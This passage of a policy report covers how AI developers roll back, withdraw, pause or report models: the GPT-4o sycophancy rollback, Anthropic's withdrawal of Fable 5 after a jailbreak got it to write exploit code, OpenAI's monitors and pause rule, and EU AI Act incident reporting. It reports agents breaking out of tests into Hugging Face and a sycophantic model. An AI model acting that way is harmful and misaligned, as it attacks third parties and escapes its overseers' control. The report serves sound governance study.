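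This was an easy case for a rollback because OpenAI ran the app itself, the previous version had been out of use for only a few days, and ChatGPT's users still had a working product throughout. Even so, about five days passed between the start of the release and the end of the rollback, and the technical work took one of them. If the fault could have caused serious harm within hours, the quick change to the system prompt would have mattered far more than the rollback. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish these two steps as containment and repair. OpenAI did not say who made the decision or mention any threshold set beforehand. Staff recognised the problem from early use and feedback and then judged what to do.

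### Anthropic's withdrawal of its best models in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report.

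Anthropic received a government export control order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic cut off access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

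Anthropic had announced the suspension on its status page by 8:50 p.m., about three and a half hours after the order arrived, judging by the copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). At 9:26 p.m. Amazon's cloud service announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The last request may have got through earlier or later than these announcements. At 4:25 the next morning, Netlify, a web-hosting company that passes its customers' requests on to AI models, reported that requests for Fable 5 were failing, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026).

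Customers had no warning, and Anthropic apologised to them. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available but were not always an adequate substitute. A writer for the technology site ServeTheHome had a software project "stopped in its tracks" because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate on it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to examine how far they had built AI models into their systems and what they might need to do to keep their businesses running.

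On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the 30 June decision to a new evaluation of the risk of diversion, meaning the risk that the models might reach people who should not have them. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal, with access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow as quickly as possible. While the model was withdrawn, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards.

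Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 shows that a developer can cut off all its customers' access to its best hosted model in an evening, even when other companies' clouds also offer it. It doesn't show whether a developer would do so on its own judgement, because Anthropic was obeying an order that it thought mistaken. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". When it tested other models on the same task, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to hinder an attacker who knew the technique.

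Fable 5 was also easier to withdraw because it had been out for only three days. O'Brien and colleagues noted that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products could depend on either. They worried that companies would be less willing to pull models that customers had built into many applications. Withdrawing Fable 5 interrupted people's work, but it doesn't show what would happen if a developer withdrew a model that hospitals or banks had relied on for a year.

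Anthropic's difficulty with nationality shows why developers need to prepare for milder responses in advance. Excluding one group of users is a smaller step than withdrawing a model, but Anthropic could not take it that night because it lacked the information to identify users by nationality. Two weeks later it was able to restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of approved organisations, an allowlist of the kind O'Brien and colleagues describe. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality beforehand, many of its American customers might have kept their access throughout.

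Anthropic may not have shut the models down. In its statements of 12 and 30 June, it described ending access for customers and users, but did not say whether American employees, whom the order did not cover, still used the models internally.

Some of the arrangements Anthropic announced when the models returned were still plans. It said it would "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations" after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class, and that it was "creating a team" to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Neither statement gives a time limit for confirming how severe a jailbreak is, although confirmation could be the slowest part of the response.

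### Why developers cannot recall open weights

The steps Anthropic took with Fable 5 in one evening would have achieved much less if it had published the model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their scheme because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. Developers block accounts, cap prompts and filter outputs on servers that they or their partners control, so these measures don't affect downloaded copies. A developer can take down the official download page, but people who already have the model can pass it on.

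Theft of a closed model's weights would have the same result. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep control of access, and to take particular care when a partner company holds the weights.

Open weights can also create problems for models that a company controls. *Deployment corrections* describes another invented case, in which one company's weights leak and people use the leaked model to devise attacks on a second company's hosted model. The attacks get past the second company's filters faster than it can repair them. The second company considers keeping access for approved customers, but decides that attackers could break into those customers' accounts. It withdraws its own model, since nobody can recall the leaked one.

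As with monitoring, a developer that publishes weights can describe emergency responses only for the copies it hosts itself. Z.AI's 12-hour rollback, for example, would not affect copies hosted elsewhere. The main Chinese rules have the same limit because they apply to providers of generative AI services. The 2023 measures require these providers to promptly remove unlawful content, retrain or adjust their models where necessary, and report to the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's entries for DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba.

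Developers of open-weight models can offer evidence about the release decision instead of a plan to recall the weights, such as what they tested, who had early access, and what would have made them stop. During the staged release of GLM-5.3, for example, Z.AI could still have cancelled publication while only its security partners had the model. A commitment to halt deployment when safeguards are not ready is one of several safeguards for a hosted model, but it is almost the only one left for an open-weight model, and it has to take effect before the first public download.

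## What events have developers said will make them act?

A complete trigger has six parts: what the developer measures, the level that counts, who decides, the deadline, the action, and whom the developer tells. For example, a hypothetical company might publish a rule that its security lead must withdraw a coding agent within four hours once two customers have confirmed a break-in. This rule includes the first five parts but doesn't say whom the company will tell, so other customers might keep using the agent without knowing about the break-ins.

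The table shows the results of this test for four real triggers. Two are from version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026. The other two are OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and its security alert, from *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August.

| | Anthropic: automated AI research | Anthropic: delay when ahead | OpenAI: Critical capability | OpenAI: security alert |
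|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The pace of AI progress, and whether models could replace research staff | Its own models and its rivals' progress | Test results and expert judgement | Models' internal activity and actions in training and tests |
| Level that counts | Twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of automation, or models able to replace all research staff | A model past the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | A meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm without precedent | A likely breach of a critical security boundary |
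| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | Safety, security and research teams |
| Deadline | None for new safeguards | None | No set number of days | 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm |
| Action | More security research, logging and testing | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or loses its lead | Add safeguards during development | Pause the activity |
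| Whom it tells | Board, governing trust and the public, in periodic risk reports | Board, governing trust and the public, in periodic risk reports | The public, in findings published with each major release | The same three teams |

Only the security alert has a deadline measured in minutes or days, and OpenAI introduced it for research work rather than for customers' use of a model.

### Triggers based on what a model can do

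Most triggers that developers have published concern a model's abilities in tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of 12 developers as of December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

OpenAI requires safeguards at two levels of model capability. A model at the High level can significantly increase existing risks, for example by giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon, and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level needs them during development. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), then applied its strictest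 security rules to work on Astra without waiting for proof that it had them.

The threshold is harder to define for automated AI research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, so that two years' progress at the old rate takes one year. In Anthropic's illustration, developers ordinarily use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain. Fitting two such years into one would produce a gain of about 81-fold. It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the change, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

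On 10 November Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged with some uncertainty that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned only that model, while the disclosure concerned the direction of the company's research.

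METR, an outside evaluator, had already found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). By METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of the required doubling, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold, according to Zinner. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had already passed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Other readers cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October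 2026* (2026).

A company that bases this decision on expectations can act sooner than one that waits for benchmark results, which describe past research and may come too late. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop anything. It plans to log all critical AI development work, use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour, and make its own testers better at finding jailbreaks than the outside participants in its bug bounty programmes. If it publishes a heavily redacted risk report on models past the threshold, it must have an outside organisation review the full version. On 10 November it was still "evaluating the implications".

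Anthropic made the disclosure in a regulatory filing for its planned share sale. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Under its policy, Anthropic publishes an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. That deadline does not clearly cover a finding about models that do not exist yet.

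### Triggers based on what happens in use

Capability thresholds don't help much when the problem is something other than an unexpected ability in the model. In June, for example, Amazon's researchers exposed a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. The sycophantic GPT-4o update also crossed no threshold for dangerous abilities. Developers need separate triggers for events such as a widespread method of bypassing safeguards, a confirmed harmful use, or an unauthorised action by a model.

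OpenAI's security alert is the most complete published example. The company introduced it after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors picking up a problem. If the problem looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

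This rule is useful because doubt is enough to trigger a pause, and the teams do not have to prove that the model did anything wrong. But an agent could keep working for about an hour after the monitors first notice a problem, and longer if they notice it late. The monitoring also uses a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of the amount used by the activity it covers. OpenAI requires the monitoring for training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model, and for all use of Astra with tools.

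The triggers that developers have published for acting on deployed models have more gaps. Anthropic sets no deadline for confirming a severe jailbreak, and OpenAI does not specify what evidence would make it reassess a deployed model. The EU's requirement that developers state when a safety justification would fail might help close the gap at OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found no procedure at xAI linking a breach of the company's thresholds to deployment decisions.

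### How the pause commitments changed

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy in 2023 committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

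The rewrite of 24 February 2026 ended that commitment. Anthropic now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is the clear lead described in the table. The second is strong evidence that every rival that has a comparably advanced model, or is about to have one, can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic will then delay until it matches their precautions.

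Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, though a pause may be most needed then. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition of a clear lead may seldom be met.

In April, Anthropic added an assurance to its policy that it may pause in other circumstances too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily decide whether to go ahead. But if a major reason for going ahead is that rivals pose similar risks, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must both approve the risk report.

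Until April 2025, OpenAI's framework ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a "medium risk", Fortune (2025) reported. Under the revised version, OpenAI can release a High-capability model if its safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently. It may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, according to The Decoder. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the competitor's. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again to cover training as well as deployment.

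Google DeepMind's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark the abilities at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. In December 2025, METR listed Google DeepMind's framework, then at version 3.0, among those with conditions for halting both deployment and development. By summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute judged that Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally as dangerous limits approached. The Institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of its executives.

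The Institute called on Anthropic to reverse the changes in version 3.0 of its policy and on Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding". It asked OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group and to promise to notify authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have expressed support for a coordinated pause under certain conditions. The Institute points out that these proposals do not define what would start or end the pause, or who would judge.

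Anthropic's main argument for flexibility is that the danger depends on the whole industry. If a careful company stops while others continue, it says, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The company also found that listing the exact safeguards for future models in advance was too rigid, because nobody yet knows which tests and protections those models will need.

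Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments. Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, but a company that promises to pause and later withdraws the promise gives people less to rely on than one that states its conditions at the start.

The argument about competition is strongest for pauses in training, because a rival can overtake a developer that pauses. It is much weaker for incidents involving deployed models. If a company's agent is breaking into someone's computers, stopping it prevents further damage by that agent, whatever other companies do. A developer that will not promise to pause training unilaterally could still commit to firm triggers for withdrawing or restricting a deployed model.

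### When to tell the police

Developers also have to decide when a user's conversations justify contacting the police. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. It considered telling the Canadian police then, but decided the account did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It contacted the police after the shooting.

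Later that month OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made the threshold more flexible. Its staff could now refer a user when there might be a risk of imminent violence, even if the user had not discussed the target, method and timing of an attack. It had brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases, and promised to set up a direct contact with the Canadian police. OpenAI said it would have referred the account under the new rules.

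The old threshold was a poor fit for cases where OpenAI banned the user. Nearly eight months passed between the ban and the attack, so the danger may well not have been imminent in June. But after closing the account, OpenAI could no longer monitor it for signs that the danger was growing. The attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the shooting. A company that bans someone for violent content may therefore have to decide at the time of the ban whether to tell the police, using whatever evidence it has.

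A lower threshold also has drawbacks. Suppose a developer bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of the users would go on to attack someone. If the developer referred every banned user to the police, they would receive 2,000 names for each future attacker. Most would belong to people who were writing fiction, venting anger or in distress, and a visit from armed officers could itself be dangerous. Police would also have less time for each case. Human review can reduce these numbers, but the reviewers see only what the person typed. Where a company sets its threshold therefore matters a great deal, and the public can learn little about that from the word "imminent" alone.

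### The training delay of November 2026

Developers sometimes act when no published trigger requires it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and lasts at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei's essay said Anthropic had decided that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei wrote that neither a safety or security incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay. Anthropic also reportedly paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could keep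 up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

Anthropic gave up time in a close race by delaying, which is evidence that developers can act without a rule. The delay also surprised people who had read Anthropic's documents. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded from the company's share filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that it would not slow the frontier by itself. Outsiders could not have predicted the delay from the published policy, and they can't use it to predict the next one. The higher standard is a sensible reason to wait, but the passage announcing the delay doesn't define it, so outsiders can't check in January whether Anthropic has met it.

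*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that stopping AI development altogether is both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This trigger depends on the company's belief rather than on a measurement.

OpenAI's pause in the summer had more visible causes: the Hugging Face break-in and the Astra results. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) on the latest models it intended to release while it strengthened its defences. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold until OpenAI had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. Even in this case, OpenAI chose the length of the pause and the standard for resuming only after these events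 had happened.

Staff who use their judgement instead of fixed triggers can respond to problems nobody planned for, as OpenAI's staff did with the GPT-4o update. Anthropic gave a similar reason for moving away from fixed tests in 2024, saying that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or set off an alarm well before the real danger point. Fixed triggers are more useful when time is short or stopping would cost the company money, because staff don't have to persuade their managers first. They also let outsiders see when a company has failed to act.

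The best choice depends on how disruptive a false alarm would be. Halting one agent for an hour disrupts little, so a developer can make that automatic and let people decide afterwards whether it was necessary. Withdrawing a model from every customer, or delaying the next one for months, is so disruptive that people have to use some judgement, though the developer can still name in advance who will decide and by when. OpenAI applies this approach to research work with its security alert, where a short pause inconveniences only its own staff. Its August announcement gives no standard for restarting an activity once the teams have paused it.

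## What must developers tell regulators and the public in the European Union?

Developers choose for themselves which events will make them restrict or withdraw a model, but European Union law requires some of them to tell a regulator when a model has contributed to serious harm. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, imposes this duty on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, which could cause harm on a large scale. They must report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). They must also keep records of incidents and, where appropriate, inform national authorities.

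The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A code of practice specifies how many days developers have to report an incident and what a report should contain, which Article 55 does not.

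Article 73 of the Act contains a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The law firm Freshfields points out that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 doesn't apply to the duty in Article 55.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the Code, which appeared on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, according to the European Commission page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accept the Code as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. In the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues caution that even following the Code is not conclusive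 evidence of compliance.

The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers monitoring and incidents. Euronews (2026) reported that Meta, which has not signed, is the notable exception among leading Western developers. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI are also not on the list. The Act still applies to non-signatories that offer a sufficiently advanced model in the EU, but they have not agreed to the Code's deadlines.

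Developers also have longer, until 2 August 2027, to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Monitoring, outside testers and withdrawal

Measure 3.5 of the chapter requires signatories to monitor a model after putting it on the market. They use the results to judge whether the model's risks are still acceptable and whether they need to update their report to the AI Office. If a signatory builds its own product on the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it must monitor the model there too.

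Samwald and colleagues list 11 possible monitoring methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties, searches of public forums and known malware, and privacy-protecting logging. Signatories must take the list into account but don't have to use every method. The measure sets no minimum share of traffic and no maximum error rate, so the AI Office must judge whether each company's monitoring is "appropriate".

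The rules on outside evaluators are more specific. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought if available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can then test both how well the safeguards work and what an attacker could do after getting past them. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, and must not retaliate against those who test responsibly. They can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. They don't have to provide this access for a model they can show is at least as safe as one already judged safe.

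Measure 4.2 comes closest to setting a condition for withdrawal. Signatories may go on developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or can be expected to become so soon, signatories must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". They must also add safeguards and assess the risks again.

The company writes its own test of which risks are acceptable, though it has to justify the test to the AI Office and allow a safety margin. For the main risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. A company that finds a risk unacceptable has agreed to act, but Measure 4.2 of the Code sets no deadline for doing so.

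### When the argument for safety stops holding

Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, the report must give a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. It must also explain how the company decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

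A company might argue that it can safely offer a model with strong hacking abilities because a classifier blocks nearly all dangerous requests. That argument depends on nobody having a reliable way past the classifier, so if someone finds one, Measure 7.6 requires the company to update its report. Other reasons for an update include new tools that change what the model can do, a major change in how people use it, and evidence that the original tests were materially inaccurate.

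A serious incident or near miss involving "a similar model" is also a reason for an update. A company may therefore have to re-examine its own argument after a competitor's near miss, if it learns of it.

As a signatory, OpenAI has agreed to give the AI Office conditions of this kind, which its public framework lacks.

The deadline for updating a model report depends on what prompted the update. A company that deliberately changes a model must finish the update before releasing the change. After an unexpected event, it has "a reasonable amount of time". It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, their abilities have not changed or a more capable model will replace them within a month. The company must send each update to the AI Office within five business days of giving it final approval, so a slow internal review can delay the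 information without breaking the five-day rule.

### Reporting an incident

Developers often learn of harm from other people, so Measure 9.1 requires signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases as well as their own monitoring. They must also tell users, business customers and others how to report incidents to the developer or to the authorities.

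Suppose a customer's coding agent breaks into a water company's computers on 1 March. The water company needs until 10 March to trace the break-in to the agent. It tells the developer, which confirms the link from its logs that day. The reporting period starts on 10 March, when the developer became aware that its model was involved. Its length depends on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Time allowed for the first report | Latest date in the example |
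|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 12 March |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days | 15 March |
| A death | 10 days | 20 March |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 25 March |

For the break-in alone, the developer has until 15 March. If the agent had also permanently wrecked the pumps supplying a city, the deadline would be 12 March. The developer can't wait for proof, because a reasonably likely link between its model and the harm is enough to start the process. The Code covers cybersecurity breaches more explicitly than the Act, whose definition of a serious incident doesn't mention them.

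Under Measure 9.2, the first report gives the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. It also covers what the developer has done or plans to do in response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. The root-cause analysis, which can come later, describes the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

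While the incident continues, the developer must send updates at least every four weeks. If it files its first report on 15 March, the first two updates are due by 12 April and 10 May. If the incident ends on 20 May, the developer has 60 days to send the final report, so the complete explanation could arrive as late as 19 July, 140 days after the break-in.

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The template's fields follow the list in the Code. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

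The root-cause analysis depends on evidence, and Samwald and colleagues warn that companies may lose or overwrite relevant information before they become aware of an incident. The developer in the example heard about the break-in after nine days. If the water company had taken six weeks, a developer that deletes its logs after 30 days might have had no record of the agent's instructions. For a customer with zero data retention, the developer might have had no record even after nine days. Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep their incident records for at least five years, but this doesn't restore conversations they have already deleted.

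If the agent had tried to enter the water company's network and failed, the developer would not have had to file an incident report. The AI Office may still learn of near misses if the developer includes them as part of a pattern in a report on a later incident, or cites them as the reason for updating its Model Report.

### What the public can see

The AI Office receives much more than the public does:

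| Document | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Unredacted, within five business days of the company's approval | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model Report | By the time of release, with redactions only where national security law requires them | A summary on the same condition, with high-level descriptions of the risk results and safeguards |
| Incident reports | Within the deadlines above, with redactions only where other EU law requires them | Nothing required by the Code |

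The AI Office can let a company acting in good faith deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, the company must send a shorter version that includes its argument for safety and the conditions under which the argument would fail.

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as one already judged safe. METR's sample framework, which draws mainly on the Code, also contains a commitment to publish summaries only "as necessary", so a company that copied its wording would keep the same discretion.

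The measure calls for high-level descriptions of results and safeguards but doesn't mention the conditions under which the argument for safety would fail. A summary can therefore leave out those conditions, even though they would best help outsiders judge whether a company should have withdrawn a model. The Code also doesn't prescribe a format, so a company could treat an existing system card or safety framework as its summary. Readers could not tell from that document alone what the full report contained.

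In the water company example, the developer could meet every deadline without telling the public anything. Article 78 of the Act requires the AI Office to protect confidential information. Customers using the same agent might hear about the break-in from the water company or a journalist, or not at all.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It has opened confidential channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reports that officials can demand technical records, examine how models work, question staff and order changes.

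Before August, the Commission depended more on companies' cooperation. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, The Next Web reported. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told the outlet that the Commission can now fine a company for refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. The Commission can therefore punish concealment without proving that the model was dangerous.

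The largest fine is 3% of yearly sales, or €300 million for a company that sells €10 billion a year. Accounts differ on whether the AI Office can do more than impose fines. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told MLex (2026) that fines are its strongest power and that it cannot restrict models from the European market. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's overview of the Code lists model recalls among the enforcement actions available from August. Scannell added that a restriction might achieve little if people could still get the model on the internet.

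An amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July, just before enforcement began. It gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). It also postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 and added new prohibited uses, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendment did not postpone enforcement for general-purpose models.

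The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it sent questions to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, later said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

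OpenAI and Anthropic told EU officials about their agents' break-ins during tests and voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin's account of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was "currently assessing the replies", according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

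The decision is also partly political. The Next Web reported that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November to back full enforcement of the AI Act.

### Do the rules cover internal testing?

Any case against OpenAI or Anthropic will probably depend on Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But it is unclear how the article applies when a model escapes from a closed test and attacks real computers.

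OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation of an unreleased model. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, of the think tank cep, argues that Article 55(1)(c) applies only to models already on the market, so the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, objects that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. If so, that is a strong reason to think OpenAI had a duty to report the break-in.

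It is less clear whether the Act requires a company to report a break-in by a model that nobody outside the company had used. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says companies should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident" (quoted in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115*). Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves. Commission guidelines, quoted in METR's sample framework, count a model's life from the start of its main training run and require developers to assess and reduce risks throughout that life. By signing the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic also promised to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", but the Code is voluntary, so this promise doesn't settle what the Act requires.

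The Commission told MLex in September that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Under this reading, the Act would cover many internal tests, but a company could not know beforehand which ones. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty." He thinks the Act needs updating if the exemption does cover models that escape during tests. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues against reading the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

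People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The main question would then be whether the companies took enough care beforehand, rather than whether they reported on time. The dispute over the exemption would remain, because Article 2(8) limits the whole Act, not just its reporting duty.

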